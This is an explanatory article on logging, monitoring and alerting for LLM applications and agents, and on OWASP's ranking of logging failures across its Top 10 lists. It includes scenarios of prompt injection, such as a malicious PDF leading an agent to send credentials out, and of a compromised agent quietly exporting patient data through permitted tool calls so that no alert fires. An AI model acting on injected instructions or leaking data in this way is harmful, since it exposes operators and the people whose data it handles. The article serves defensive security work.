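# Logging and monitoring as security controls for AI systems, and their place in the OWASP rankings

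## What logging and monitoring do in an AI system

Logging and monitoring let the operators of a computer system find out what has happened in it. Logging stores a record of each event. Monitoring checks those records for signs of attack, misuse or failure, and alerting reports those signs to a person or program that must respond. In a system built around a large language model (LLM), which generates text in reply to text, the events include what a user typed, which documents the system fetched, what the model wrote and what the surrounding software did as a result.

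The vocabulary of logging and monitoring comes from ordinary software operations. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a log as a record of the events in an organisation's systems and networks. In everyday use, the word also means a single time-stamped entry in that record. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises this kind of data, and its *Observability primer* points out that log messages usually lack context, such as where in the program they came from. A trace supplies the context by linking the records of one request. It consists of spans, each covering one piece of work with its name, timing and other details. A root span covers the whole request, and the spans for the individual steps nest beneath it. Telemetry is the widest term, for all the data that a running system emits about itself. It covers logs, traces and measurements such as error rates or, with language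 models, counts of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes.

Logging, monitoring and alerting can fail separately. A company may log every action of its AI system in a file that nobody opens. Or a program may scan the file and flag a suspicious entry on a Friday night, but nobody looks at the dashboard until Monday. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks. In 2025 it added "alerting" to the name of its logging category for web applications, to stress that someone has to act on what the logs contain. *Security Logging and Alerting Failures*, on myctrl.tools, reproduces the category's text, which also covers the opposite failure, where there are so many false alarms that staff recognise the real one too late or not at all.

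### Detection and prevention

Security specialists class all of this as detective controls, measures that reveal an incident. Shared Assessments, a risk-management organisation, defines a detective control as a technique for recognising a change that may affect operations and alerting management to it, a definition adapted from a handbook for US bank examiners. A permission check, which is a preventive control, keeps salaries private by refusing an AI system access to the payroll, whereas by the time a log entry records that the system opened the payroll, the system has already read it.

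Monitoring determines when to respond to an attack, and the response stops it. The two are easy to confuse when a program checks each action that a model proposes and holds back the suspicious ones before they run. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide to attacks on deployed AI systems, treats them separately. Earlier detection lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, while the reduction in damage depends mainly on the type and speed of the response. An automatic block can reduce the damage to zero if the detection is certain enough. But blocking too readily cuts off legitimate users, so the guide accepts that a log entry may be enough when confidence is low or the stakes are negligible.

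After an attack succeeds, most of what the operator can still do depends on records. Microsoft's *MCP08* describes a scenario in which an attacker steals customer data for three weeks and the victim learns of it from an external report. There are no logs of which tools the attacker used, which data was taken or whose it was. The security team can't determine the scope of the breach, so it can't notify the right customers, and it can't prove to regulators that the incident is over.

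OWASP's 2025 text in myctrl.tools describes an actual breach at a children's health plan whose website operator had no logging or monitoring. An outside party told the plan's provider that an attacker had accessed and modified sensitive health records of more than 3.5 million children. The intrusion could have begun in 2013, over seven years earlier. Logging would not have fixed the significant vulnerabilities the developers had left open, but it might have led to the intrusion being discovered sooner.

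Containment is more urgent for AI systems that act on their own, because a compromised one may keep acting while investigators work out what happened. OWASP therefore wants operators to be able to cut off its tools, revoke its credentials or isolate its session without relying on the system itself. Operators need logs to identify the right session and credentials. They also need to suspend routine log deletion so that evidence isn't lost during the investigation.

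Some of the people around OWASP's AI work would start with limits on the system rather than with logging. In the September announcement from OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded its LLM list, argues for assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and for putting enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity wants operators to limit in advance what a fooled system can reach. This order seems right, because a working limit prevents damage that a log would only record. But a useful system needs some permissions, and limits can be wrong for months if nobody compares them with what the system actually does.

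### One request through an agent

In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, over several steps. Suppose an online shop runs an agent for customer service, and a customer asks it for a refund on a late parcel. Three parties handle the request: the shop, which operates the application; the model provider; and a payment company, whose refund service the agent uses as a tool.

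The customer's message first reaches the shop's own software, which can log it with the time, the account and a session identifier that links later records to it. The software then searches the shop's documents for passages about refunds, a step called retrieval, and adds them to the text that the model will receive. The shop can also record which passages it used. OWASP advises logging identifiers and hashes (short fingerprints that change whenever the text changes) instead of the passages themselves, because data can also leak from a log of the model's full input.

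If somebody adds a document to the collection without going through the shop's usual import process, the import logs will contain nothing about it. Only the database's own log of writes can show how its passages got there, and a fourth company may hold that log if the shop rents its database.

The shop's software then calls the model by sending the customer's message, the passages and the developer's instructions to the model provider. Both the shop and the provider can record the exchange. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define a common format for the shop's records, with fields for the model's name and the number of tokens. Recording the text of the messages is opt-in, so a shop that keeps the defaults may be able to show that its agent sent 100 tokens and received 180, but not what the messages said. The provider receives the text, but how much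 it keeps, and for how long, depends on its policies and the contract, so an investigator at the shop can't count on getting it back.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes a model call as either generating a response or requesting a tool call. Here, the model requests a tool call to refund a specific amount on a specific order. A tool call is only a request to run a function outside the model, so other software has to carry it out. If the agent reaches the refund service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data, the request goes to an MCP server. This program makes the tool available, and either the shop or the payment company may run it.

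OWASP's *MCP08:2025* (2025), an entry on missing records in MCP systems, recommends detailed logging at the agent, the tool and the network. The records differ a good deal in what they can prove:

- The agent's record, which the shop holds, can connect the refund to the conversation that led to it.
- The tool's record, which the payment company holds if it runs the service, contains a valid request from a known business customer. The conversation and the retrieved documents are normally absent, because the payment company never received them.
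- The network record, from a firewall or proxy, may establish little more than that data went to a certain address at a certain time. OWASP suggests it for piecing together a minimal timeline when the other records are missing.

The payment service then returns a result, such as a confirmation number, which both companies can log. The shop's software passes the result to the model in a further model call, and the model writes the answer to the customer. The shop may filter or shorten that answer before displaying it. If the customer later complains about what the agent promised, a record of the model's output won't reliably show what the customer saw unless the shop also recorded how it changed the output.

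A security information and event management system (SIEM) joins such records by collecting and correlating logs from many sources. The Australian Signals Directorate's *What is SIEM?* says this data would otherwise be extremely complex and scattered. However, a SIEM can correlate only the logs it receives, and the shop can get records from the model provider and the payment company only by agreement. The shop has even less visibility if it rents the whole agent as a remote service, which OpenTelemetry distinguishes from an agent that runs in the same process as its caller. Retrieval and tool calls may then happen entirely on someone else's machines, and the shop may see little beyond the request it sent and the answer it received.

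### Why AI incidents are hard to see and to replay

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. In its list of MCP risks, OWASP compares it with classic injection attacks on websites, where an attacker might enter database commands in a form field. Because those commands are written in a formal language, a monitoring rule can look for its syntax in fields meant for a name or a date. But a language model interprets ordinary prose, so an instruction to forward a file can have any wording, and it can arrive in anything the software converts to text, including a scanned page. In one of OWASP's attack scenarios, text in a malicious PDF causes an agent to fetch credentials and send them to an outside domain. The operator has no logs of what entered the model's context or of the network calls, so investigators have nothing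 to examine.

OWASP's contributors have ranked prompt injection first among LLM risks three times running, despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Attackers may have had little success, or some injections may have gone unreported because operators who keep no record of what the model read will struggle to recognise an injection afterwards.

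An attack on an agent can also succeed without causing the events that conventional monitoring relies on, such as failed logins and refused requests. An agent that follows a planted instruction may cause neither, since it uses its own valid credentials and tools that it has permission to use. OWASP gives the hypothetical case of a compromised agent in a healthcare analytics system that exports patient data in small amounts through legitimate tool calls. Detailed telemetry is off, no alert fires, and the theft continues for months. Turning on the telemetry would help only if someone examined the calls together, because each export could look routine on its own. Signs of the attack could include an unusual total over many sessions, or a sensitive operation soon after the agent has read external content. OWASP recommends monitoring for such sequences, which requires records that preserve the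 order of calls and link them across sessions.

The speed and number of agents also make monitoring harder. In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released guidance with partner agencies from five countries, warning that agents' autonomy and interconnectedness introduce "accountability gaps". For example, if one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent's log may contain the first agent's name but no human's. Where agents outpace human review, OWASP suggests automated analysers or defensive agents that can trigger containment, but cautions that a defensive agent gives attackers another target.

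Failures in an AI system can be hard to replay. Investigators can often reproduce an ordinary software fault by giving the program the same input, but a language model typically picks each token by a weighted random draw, so the same input may give a different output. Callers can sometimes fix the seed, the number that starts the random draw, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result". The model version can also change while the general name used to request it stays the same. The OpenTelemetry conventions have separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded, with "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as the example values. Someone may also have edited the retrieved documents before the investigation. In the shop's case, an exact replay with live tools would issue the refund a second time.

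OpenTelemetry recommends tracing for distributed software in general because such software often has problems that engineers can't reproduce on their own machines. With an AI agent, the choice of action can also differ from one run to the next, and that choice is usually what an investigator wants to explain. The investigator therefore has to rely on records made at the time. OWASP notes that a digital signature over the response alone proves little when the same input could have produced another response, and that a signed record should bind the input, the model version and the settings to the output.

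Many agents also write out a plan or a chain of reasoning as they work. This text is model output and may not match the computation that produced the action, so OWASP tells investigators to reconstruct inputs, outputs and actions, "not hidden intent". The records also have to be complete and searchable, as TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* says. Their volume can be large because an organisation may run many agents. The article cites a Google Cloud survey of 3,466 senior business leaders in which 39 per cent reported more than ten agents in production.

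### OWASP's separate lists

OWASP ranks risks separately for web applications (its general Top 10), agents, LLM applications and MCP. It launched the agent list in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025) and published the current LLM list in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). The MCP list is still in beta. A single product can fall under all four lists, since an agent may run inside a web application, call an LLM and reach its tools over MCP.

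Security Logging and Alerting Failures is ninth on the 2025 web list, and the MCP list has a related entry, Lack of Audit and Telemetry. The 2026 LLM list has no logging category among the ten entries named in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

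## How the logging category rose in OWASP's web application ranking

OWASP has published its Top 10 for web applications since 2003, according to DevClass (2021), and logging first appeared there in 2017, in tenth place, as Insufficient Logging and Monitoring. The category rose to ninth in 2021, when it was renamed Security Logging and Monitoring Failures, and stayed there in 2025 as Security Logging and Alerting Failures. Accounts of the 2025 edition sometimes misdate the rise. *The OWASP Top 10*, a vendor's article, describes the move from tenth to ninth as a change OWASP was considering for the 2025 update.

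The table uses two public catalogues. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of software weakness, such as failing to log an important event. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists known flaws in specific products.

| Edition | Category | Place in the list | Survey result | CWEs | CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Insufficient Logging and Monitoring | 10th | 5th | 2 | – |
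| 2021 | Security Logging and Monitoring Failures | 9th | 3rd | 4 | 242 |
| 2025 | Security Logging and Alerting Failures | 9th | voted in | 5 | 723, in the copy on myctrl.tools |

### How OWASP fills the ten places

OWASP takes eight of the ten categories from test data and the other two from a survey. The data come from companies that test software or sell tools for testing it, such as Veracode and Semgrep. The data for the 2025 edition covered more than 2.8 million applications (OWASP, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks*, 2025, introduction). Each contributor reports how many applications it tested in a given year and how many had at least one instance of each CWE. A weakness's incidence rate is the share of tested applications that have it.

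OWASP counts an application with 4,000 instances of a weakness the same as one with four. Automated tools list every instance, while human testers tend to report a weakness once however often it occurs, so a count of instances would mostly reflect whether tools or people did the testing.

OWASP next groups the CWEs into categories. For 2025 it analysed 589 CWEs and used 248, with at most 40 in any category. It then estimates how easy each CWE is to exploit and how much technical damage it does by averaging the scores of its CVEs under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard way of rating vulnerabilities. Exploitability and impact make up half of OWASP's risk equation, and incidence makes up the other half.

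In 2025 OWASP ranked twelve candidate categories on this data and promoted two based on the survey, which asks people who build and test software which risks they consider essential but underrepresented in the data. The technology company Kapernikov says 221 people responded in 2025, but OWASP's introduction doesn't give this figure.

### Tenth place in 2017

The survey was part of an effort to fix the 2017 list after an early draft provoked a lot of argument. The project changed leaders in May 2017, and at a summit in London that June, participants agreed that practitioners could choose up to two "up and coming" risks (OWASP, 2017).

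Respondents saw a list of categories that had narrowly missed a place or had come up in feedback, and ranked the four they most wanted to include. OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Methodology and Data* (2017) counts 516 responses between 2 August and 18 September. Logging came fifth. The full edition from OWASP (2017) has the scores:

- exposure of private information, 748 points
- cryptographic failures, 584
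- unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds objects from data that an attacker may have altered, 514
- authorisation bypass through an identifier that the user controls, 493
- insufficient logging and monitoring, 440

Logging still made the list because OWASP decided that private information, cryptography and authorisation bypass fitted into categories already on it. That left deserialisation and logging as the remaining candidates with the most votes.

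To place the two new categories in the 2017 list, OWASP rated each category from 1 to 3 on exploitability, prevalence, detectability and technical impact. The risk score was the average of the first three ratings, which measure likelihood, multiplied by the impact rating. Logging got 2 for exploitability, 3 for prevalence, 1 for detectability and 2 for impact, so its score was (2 + 3 + 1) / 3 × 2 = 4.0, the lowest of the ten. Injection, in first place, scored 8.0, and vulnerable components, in ninth, scored 4.7.

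Logging scored lower because OWASP gave it a 1 for detectability, the rating for weaknesses that are difficult to detect. A 1 lowers the score, presumably because attackers are less likely to find such weaknesses. But attackers benefit from missing logs even if they never learn that the logs are missing. With a 2 for detectability, logging would have tied with vulnerable components for ninth place in the first edition that included it.

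These ratings were also less precise than their decimals suggest. The leaders settled them in a meeting of about five hours, and the announcement describes everything except prevalence as "our best judgement". Even the prevalence rating is hard to check for logging. OWASP's *Top 10-2017 A10-Insufficient Logging&Monitoring* (2017) rates the problem as widespread but doesn't say what share of applications had it. Detectify, a security company, complained in *OWASP Top 10 Insufficient Logging Monitoring* (2018) that a survey-based entry left it unclear how many systems were affected.

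### One place up in 2021

OWASP's *A09:2021* (2021) says the category came from the survey, where it ranked third, and was "up slightly" from tenth. It gives no other reason for the rise, and it doesn't claim that logging had got worse since 2017 or that attackers were exploiting its absence more.

The survey result doesn't explain logging's position either. Respondents ranked server-side request forgery (SSRF) first, according to OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021), but it ended up below logging in the list. In an SSRF attack, an attacker makes a server fetch an address they choose, often one inside the company's own network. Outdated components came second in the survey but had enough test data to qualify without the vote, according to the copy of OWASP's summary in GUI Testing Wiki's *OWASP Top 10 (2021)*. The two survey places therefore went to SSRF and logging.

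| | Logging and monitoring | SSRF |
|---|---|---|
| Survey rank | 3rd | 1st |
| Place in the list | 9th | 10th |
| Average incidence rate | 6.51% | 2.72% |
| Average exploit score | 6.87 | 8.28 |
| Average impact score | 4.99 | 6.72 |
| Average testing coverage | 39.97% | 67.72% |
| Total occurrences | 53,615 | 9,503 |
| CVEs | 242 | 385 |

Logging scored higher on incidence, and SSRF scored higher on exploitability and impact. If OWASP ordered the two on their data, it must have given incidence more weight. But these tables have no overall score like the one OWASP published in 2017, so nobody outside the project can recompute logging's ninth place from them.

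The ranking method also changed between the 2017 and 2021 editions. SecurityWeek reported that the 2021 edition relied mainly on exploit and impact scores and left out detectability. Removing detectability from the 2017 ratings and averaging the other two likelihood factors gives logging a score of 5.0, level with vulnerable components and above deserialisation at 4.5. Logging would then have ranked joint eighth. This arithmetic can't explain the actual 2021 result, because that edition used new data and new groupings, but it shows that a change of formula can easily produce a one-place difference between the two editions.

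Another reason not to read much into the rise is that, in both editions, logging ranked below all eight categories that OWASP had chosen from test data. It rose only because the other category chosen by survey was above it in 2017 (deserialisation, in eighth place) and below it in 2021 (SSRF, in tenth).

In 2025, OWASP folded SSRF into Broken Access Control, the top-ranked category. It had hoped in 2021 that small categories like SSRF would draw attention and later merge into larger ones. The other survey place in 2025 appears to have gone to Software Supply Chain Failures, which OWASP describes as overwhelmingly voted a top concern despite its limited presence in the data. That category ranks third, and its exploit and impact scores were the highest of any category. A survey entry can evidently rank near the top, but logging kept the same position it held in 2021.

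### What counts as a logging failure

In the 2017 survey the category comprised two CWEs, both about records that are missing or incomplete. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2021 Category A09:2021*, from the organisation that maintains the CWE catalogue, lists four. They are easiest to tell apart on a login page:

- **Insufficient logging (CWE-778).** The site keeps no record of failed logins. One of OWASP's 2017 scenarios depends on such records: an attacker tries a single common password on every account and returns some days later with another. Each account that resists shows just one failed login, so the attack is visible only to someone who can compare failures across accounts.
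- **Omission of security-relevant information (CWE-223).** The site records that a login failed, but not for which account or from which address.
- **Improper output neutralisation for logs (CWE-117), or log injection.** An attacker enters a username that contains a line break followed by text in the format of a log entry, such as a successful login by an administrator. If the software copies the username into the log unaltered, the log now contains an event that never happened.
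- **Insertion of sensitive information into a log file (CWE-532).** The software logs the whole login form, including the password, and everyone with access to the logs can read it.

MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A09:2025* adds a fifth weakness, Information Loss or Omission (CWE-221), which it lists as more abstract than the other four. The addition probably changes little in practice because CWE-221, judging by its name, covers much of CWE-223, which was already in the category.

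More logging helps only with missing and incomplete records. It can make leaked secrets worse, because each additional field could record a password, and it can give attackers more opportunities for log injection.

### Why missing logs barely appear in test data

An automated scanner sends requests to an application and examines the responses. A failed login produces the same response whether or not the application logged the attempt, so a tester can check only with access to the logs or to the people who read them.

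Testing logging and monitoring isn't hard within one organisation. The 2017 announcement advises testers to attack the system, then ask whether anybody noticed and whether they would have responded without the prompt. Slides from an OWASP (2018) chapter meeting in Cambridge call such testing "pretty straight forward" and suggest talking to the operations team or looking in the SIEM. The 2025 text, however, calls the category "incredibly difficult to test for". The Top 10 depends on tests that scale to 2.8 million applications, and talking to each operations team isn't practical at that scale.

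The CVE register has a different gap, because it covers only flaws that someone has found and reported in particular products. A company's failure to set up logging for its own website would not appear in it. The logging category's 242 CVEs in 2021 were about 0.2 per cent of the roughly 125,000 that OWASP could match to a CWE. The 723 in myctrl.tools' copy of the 2025 text are about 0.4 per cent of 175,000. The share roughly doubled, but the category had gained a CWE and the number of CWEs with any matching CVEs had risen from 241 to 643, so better labelling may account for the increase. Broken Access Control has 32,654 CVEs in the 2025 edition, about 45 times as many as the logging category, according to a blog's summary of OWASP's pages, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026).

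The category's average incidence rate in 2021 was 6.51 per cent, more than double the rate for SSRF, but it can only reflect what contributors looked for. Average testing coverage for the logging CWEs was about 40 per cent, against 68 per cent for SSRF. The tests may also have found mainly log injection and leaked secrets, which are coding mistakes that a tool can spot by reading the source code. Missing log entries are much harder to search for because nobody wrote code for them. OWASP doesn't break the rate down by CWE on the category's page, so it is unknown how much of it concerns missing logs.

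### From monitoring to alerting

OWASP replaced "monitoring" with "alerting" in the 2025 title because, it says, "great logging with no alerting is of minimal value in identifying security incidents." But the category had covered alerting from the start. The 2017 text listed missing alert thresholds and missing procedures for escalating a response, and one of its scenarios supports the new name better than anything in the later editions.

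In that scenario, a major US retailer had an internal system that opened email attachments in isolation to check whether they were malicious. The system detected suspicious software and kept producing warnings for some time, but nobody responded. The retailer learned of the breach only after an outside bank noticed fraudulent card transactions. The logging and automated monitoring had both worked, so under a title that mentioned only "logging" and "monitoring", a manager could have marked the whole category as done.

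The 2025 edition changed the category's content as well as its name. The new failures, as reproduced on myctrl.tools, include alerts that nobody reviews within a reasonable time, alerts that staff can't process because the playbook (the written procedure for that kind of incident) is missing or out of date, and inconsistent logging, such as recording successful logins but not failed ones. The 2025 edition also recommends tamper-resistant audit trails for all transactions, not just the high-value ones specified in the 2021 edition.

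It also recommends honeytokens, which are fake records or user accounts that have no legitimate use, so any access to one is suspicious. A honeytoken in a customer database produces almost no false alarms, which makes it attractive to a team that already receives too many alerts. However, it detects an intruder only if the intruder touches it.

### The health plan and its seven years

OWASP illustrated the category with the same three breaches in 2021 and 2025. Only one clearly fits, a breach at a children's health plan whose website operator had no logging or monitoring. The other two happened at airlines, and OWASP doesn't describe what either airline logged. An Indian airline's cloud host told it about a breach "after some time". A European airline was fined £20 million after attackers harvested more than 400,000 payment records, which OWASP attributes to flaws in payment applications.

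OWASP doesn't name the health plan, but the details match Florida Healthy Kids Corporation, a state-created body that offers health and dental insurance for children. The US Justice Department's *Jelly Bean Communications Design and its Manager Settle False Claims Act Liability* dates the corporation's contract with its website company to 31 October 2013. The contract covered design, programming and hosting.

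OWASP writes that the breach "could have been in progress since 2013", which is when the company took over the website. The seven-year figure therefore appears to be an upper limit. Without logs, investigators probably could not rule out any part of the period in which the company ran the site. SC Media's *Feds fine Florida children's health insurance site 2020 hack* nevertheless calls it a seven-year hack. The plan had to notify 3.5 million people whether the intruder was there for seven years or a few months.

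If the site had recorded each access to an application form, with the time, the account and whether the visitor changed anything, investigators could have dated the intrusion and perhaps narrowed down whose records the attacker had reached. To end the intrusion early, someone would also have had to examine the entries, notice a sign such as one visitor opening thousands of families' forms, and alert a person able to act. According to the *Jelly Bean Communications Design LLC settlement*, the company's only employee was also its manager. A business that small would probably have needed to send alerts to the health plan or an outside security service for them to be useful.

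SC Media attributes the hack directly to the unpatched vulnerabilities, and the company paid $293,771 to settle allegations that it had knowingly provided deficient security. The case could just as well illustrate the category for outdated components, and that one employee would have done better to start with patching.

### A vote against test data

The category's rank is open to objection because it rests on a vote, which records opinion. The 2017 announcement claimed consensus on the two survey items because more than 500 people had responded, but that overstates the support for logging, which placed fifth. If Kapernikov's figure is right, fewer than half as many people took part in 2025. Practitioners may also vote for what they have recently read about or what their employers sell.

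OWASP's main reply is that test data are out of date. Researchers have to discover a weakness, work out how to test for it and build the test into tools, and years may pass before those tools have run on enough applications to produce statistics. A list based only on test data would miss attacks that emerged in the meantime.

OWASP had added a category to the Top 10 without supporting data before. In 2007 the project leader who later wrote the 2017 announcement added cross-site request forgery, an attack that makes a logged-in user's browser send requests the user never intended. There was no data for it, although by his estimate nearly every application was vulnerable. By 2017 the figure was below 5 per cent, largely because common programming frameworks had built in a defence. In the announcement, he credits the Top 10 with part of that success. This is his own account, and it doesn't separate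 the effect of the list from that of the frameworks, but the entry was right years before test data could have supported it.

Computer scientist David Bader argues in *OWASP Top 10 tackles supply chain risk* (2025) that the movement of misconfiguration and supply chain failures in the 2025 list validates combining data with surveys. I am wary of that inference.

Misconfiguration rose because it was more common in the test data, and the supply chain category ranks high partly because of the vote, so neither change is independent evidence that the voters were right.

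The argument about old data also fits logging less well than it fits new kinds of attack. Logging isn't new, and the vote was still needed even after OWASP's test data grew from about 114,000 applications in 2017 to more than 2.8 million in 2025. OWASP hopes that testing will catch up for supply chain failures, but it expects logging always to be underrepresented in the data. It argues separately that some important risks may never be testable at scale. This is a stronger defence of the category, but if test data can never measure the problem properly, they also can't be used to show that voters overrated it.

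Evidence from real breaches could fill gaps in the test data. OWASP cited an average of 191 days to identify a breach in 2016, and according to its announcement, the news usually came from outside the organisation. These figures support the view that detection often fails, but they don't show whether the victims had no logs, had logs that nobody read or, like the retailer, had warnings that nobody acted on.

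Some critics made a more basic objection in 2017, that missing logging is the absence of a control rather than a weakness in the software. The Cambridge slides also describe it as "a missing or ineffective control". OWASP didn't really dispute this. It answered that the community had selected the category and that organisations were still taking over half a year to detect a breach, so somebody had to fix the problem. That is a reason to include logging on a list meant to change what developers do, but not to rank it eighth rather than tenth.

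## Why OWASP's LLM list has no logging category

None of the three editions of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications has included logging as an entry. They came out in 2023, November 2024 (called the 2025 edition) and August 2026. SC Media and Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, both report the current order shown in the table. The last two columns show each entry's earlier rankings.

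| 2026 | Entry | What it covers | 2025 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data reaching a channel that nobody authorised | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | Supply Chain | Compromised models, data or platforms from outside suppliers | 3 | 5 |
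| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | Tampering with the data a model learns from or retrieves | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use that causes outages, large bills or theft of the model by copying | 10 | 4, as Model Denial of Service |
| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong but credible output that people or programs act on | 9 | 9, as Overreliance |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | Leaks of instructions and other text that the user isn't meant to see | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | – |
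| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the similarity search that selects text for the model | 8 | – |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | Passing model output to other software without checking it | 5 | 2 |

The 2023 edition had two other entries. Insecure Plugin Design, in seventh place, covered plugins with insecure inputs and insufficient access control, according to ReversingLabs. OWASP later split this entry between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain. Model Theft, in tenth place, became part of Unbounded Consumption.

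Logging rose from tenth to ninth on OWASP's web application list. On the LLM list, the entries that rose in 2026 were Unbounded Consumption, Excessive Agency and Misinformation. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls Excessive Agency's rise the biggest, but Unbounded Consumption rose four places and Excessive Agency three. However, Unbounded Consumption had ranked fourth in 2023 under a narrower title, so it only recovered part of an earlier fall, while Excessive Agency has risen in each new edition.

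Eight of the ten entries changed number in 2026, which can confuse security teams that label their alerts with OWASP's identifiers. An alert tagged LLM06 in 2025 refers to Excessive Agency, but LLM06 in the current list is Unbounded Consumption. Respan recommends recording the edition along with the identifier.

### How OWASP ranked the 2026 entries

OWASP based its earlier rankings only on a vote of practitioners. In 2026 the vote determined three quarters of the ranking and evidence from incidents determined a quarter. The project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, and 6,639 of them (86 per cent) contained enough detail to classify.

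Misinformation had the largest gap between its two rankings, near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data. The entry rose two places. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a vulnerability and files a critical ticket about it, which an engineer then spends three hours investigating.

Prompt injection came first in the vote, but incident counts alone would have put it outside the top ten. OWASP's project leads attribute the low count to a "defense effect", meaning teams work so hard against prompt injection that few clean exploits reach a public database. Invicti goes further and says the low count means the defences are working, but unnoticed attacks would also be missing from the databases.

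The weights also aren't enough for an outsider to reproduce the ranking. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incident data. If OWASP had averaged each entry's two ranks using these weights, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive Information Disclosure, the entry on which Invicti says the vote and data fully agreed, would have scored 2 and topped the list if it came second in both. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than ranks, such as each entry's share of the vote, or adjusted the order by judgement.

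Incident evidence is unlikely to get logging added to the list, however OWASP weights it. If an agent leaks patient data for months from a system with no logs, the person classifying the incident would reasonably file it under disclosure or excessive agency, because the missing logs let the leak continue but didn't cause it. Some of the 1,075 records that OWASP couldn't classify may lack detail because the victim had no logs, though public incident reports are often brief for other reasons.

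The practitioner survey makes up for this kind of gap on OWASP's web list and is the reason logging appears there. Practitioners' votes count for even more on the LLM list, so they could have voted logging onto it if OWASP had offered it as a choice.

### Whether anyone proposed a logging entry

The preparations for the 2025 edition give the best view of the choices. The July newsletter from OWASP (2024) describes votes on the existing entries, proposals for new ones and a vote on those proposals. OWASP's *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024) names four "emerging candidates" that had leaders assigned to them and were eligible for promotion to the list:

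- retrieval-augmented generation, the technique of fetching documents for a model to use in its answer
- backdoor attacks
- system prompt leakage
- insecure design

None of the candidates that had reached this stage concerns logging, though somebody may have suggested it when submissions opened that May. The 2025 list covers much of the first two under Vector and Embedding Weaknesses and Data and Model Poisoning, and system prompt leakage got its own entry. Insecure design, the candidate that applies most broadly to ordinary software, didn't get one.

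For 2026, OWASP widened existing entries and added no new ones. For example, it put instructions hidden in images or audio under Prompt Injection, and insecure code written by AI assistants under Improper Output Handling. According to Respan, OWASP reasoned that thin new categories would fragment the list without improving it. This explains why a new form of attack doesn't get its own entry when an existing one can cover it. It doesn't explain why logging has no entry, because logging is relevant to all ten entries and can't be folded into any one of them.

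The most likely explanation is that OWASP means the list to rank risks specific to LLM applications and regards logging as a mitigation, a measure that reduces those risks. This is an inference, and the evidence is stronger for the part about logging, because OWASP's advice on logging appears among the mitigations. OWASP evidently doesn't exclude a risk just because ordinary software shares it. Supply chain failures rank third on both the LLM list and the web list, and Improper Output Handling can lead to cross-site scripting, an old attack in which a website runs an attacker's code in a visitor's browser.

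### Logging inside the entries

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* lists logging, monitoring and anomaly detection as its seventh mitigation. Under this mitigation, operators monitor resource use continuously and keep logs that let them detect and respond to unusual patterns. According to Invicti, the 2026 version of the entry calls for token-based cost controls, spending caps and circuit breakers, which stop an agent automatically when it passes a limit.

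These controls depend on telemetry. Suppose the online shop with the refund agent lets each customer send 100 requests an hour. At 200 tokens per request, a customer can use 20,000 tokens an hour, but an attacker who writes requests that use 20,000 tokens each can use two million. The request limit allows both, so the shop has to count each account's tokens as the agent uses them.

A spending cap stops an account that costs too much, even if nobody reads the logs. But it won't stop an attacker who spreads requests over fifty accounts, all below the cap, to collect enough answers to train a copy of the model. Finding that attacker requires monitoring activity across accounts.

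OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives logging a smaller role. One example of the risk is an extension that needs only to read a mailbox but can also send mail. The entry's preventive measures include asking the user to approve a social media post before the software publishes it, and having the downstream system check permissions instead of leaving the decision to the model. The entry separately lists options that "will not prevent Excessive Agency" but can limit its effects.

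Logging is a detective control, so it fits with the measures that limit damage, but it can also help with prevention later. If three months of records show that the mailbox extension has never sent a message, the operator can remove its permission to send with little risk of breaking anything.

The 2026 list also treats logs as a risk. Respan reports that the Sensitive Information Disclosure category covers leaks through logs, telemetry and tool-call arguments as well as the answer shown to the user, and that OWASP wants operators to apply the same redaction rules to all of them. An operator that stores every prompt in full to watch for unusual consumption would therefore create a disclosure risk, which it could avoid by counting tokens without keeping the text.

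### Agents and the boundary between the lists

The 2026 edition covers only models that serve as a component of an application. Once a model can use tools, keep memory between sessions and cause effects in other systems, OWASP refers readers to its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. Many incidents fall on the boundary between the two, so OWASP advises reading both lists.

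Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* suggests sorting AI components by whether they can call tools, whether they carry state between sessions, and what they can write to. The shop's customer service agent can issue refunds through a payment company, so the agentic list applies to it. If the shop used the same model only to summarise product reviews, the LLM list would be more relevant.

For the summaries, the shop's records mostly need to show which reviews the model read and what it wrote. For a refund, they also need to show on whose behalf the agent acted, which service carried out the refund and whether the money moved. If the agent reached the payment service through MCP, this information may depend on software that neither the shop nor the model provider wrote.

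### The MCP list's entry on missing records

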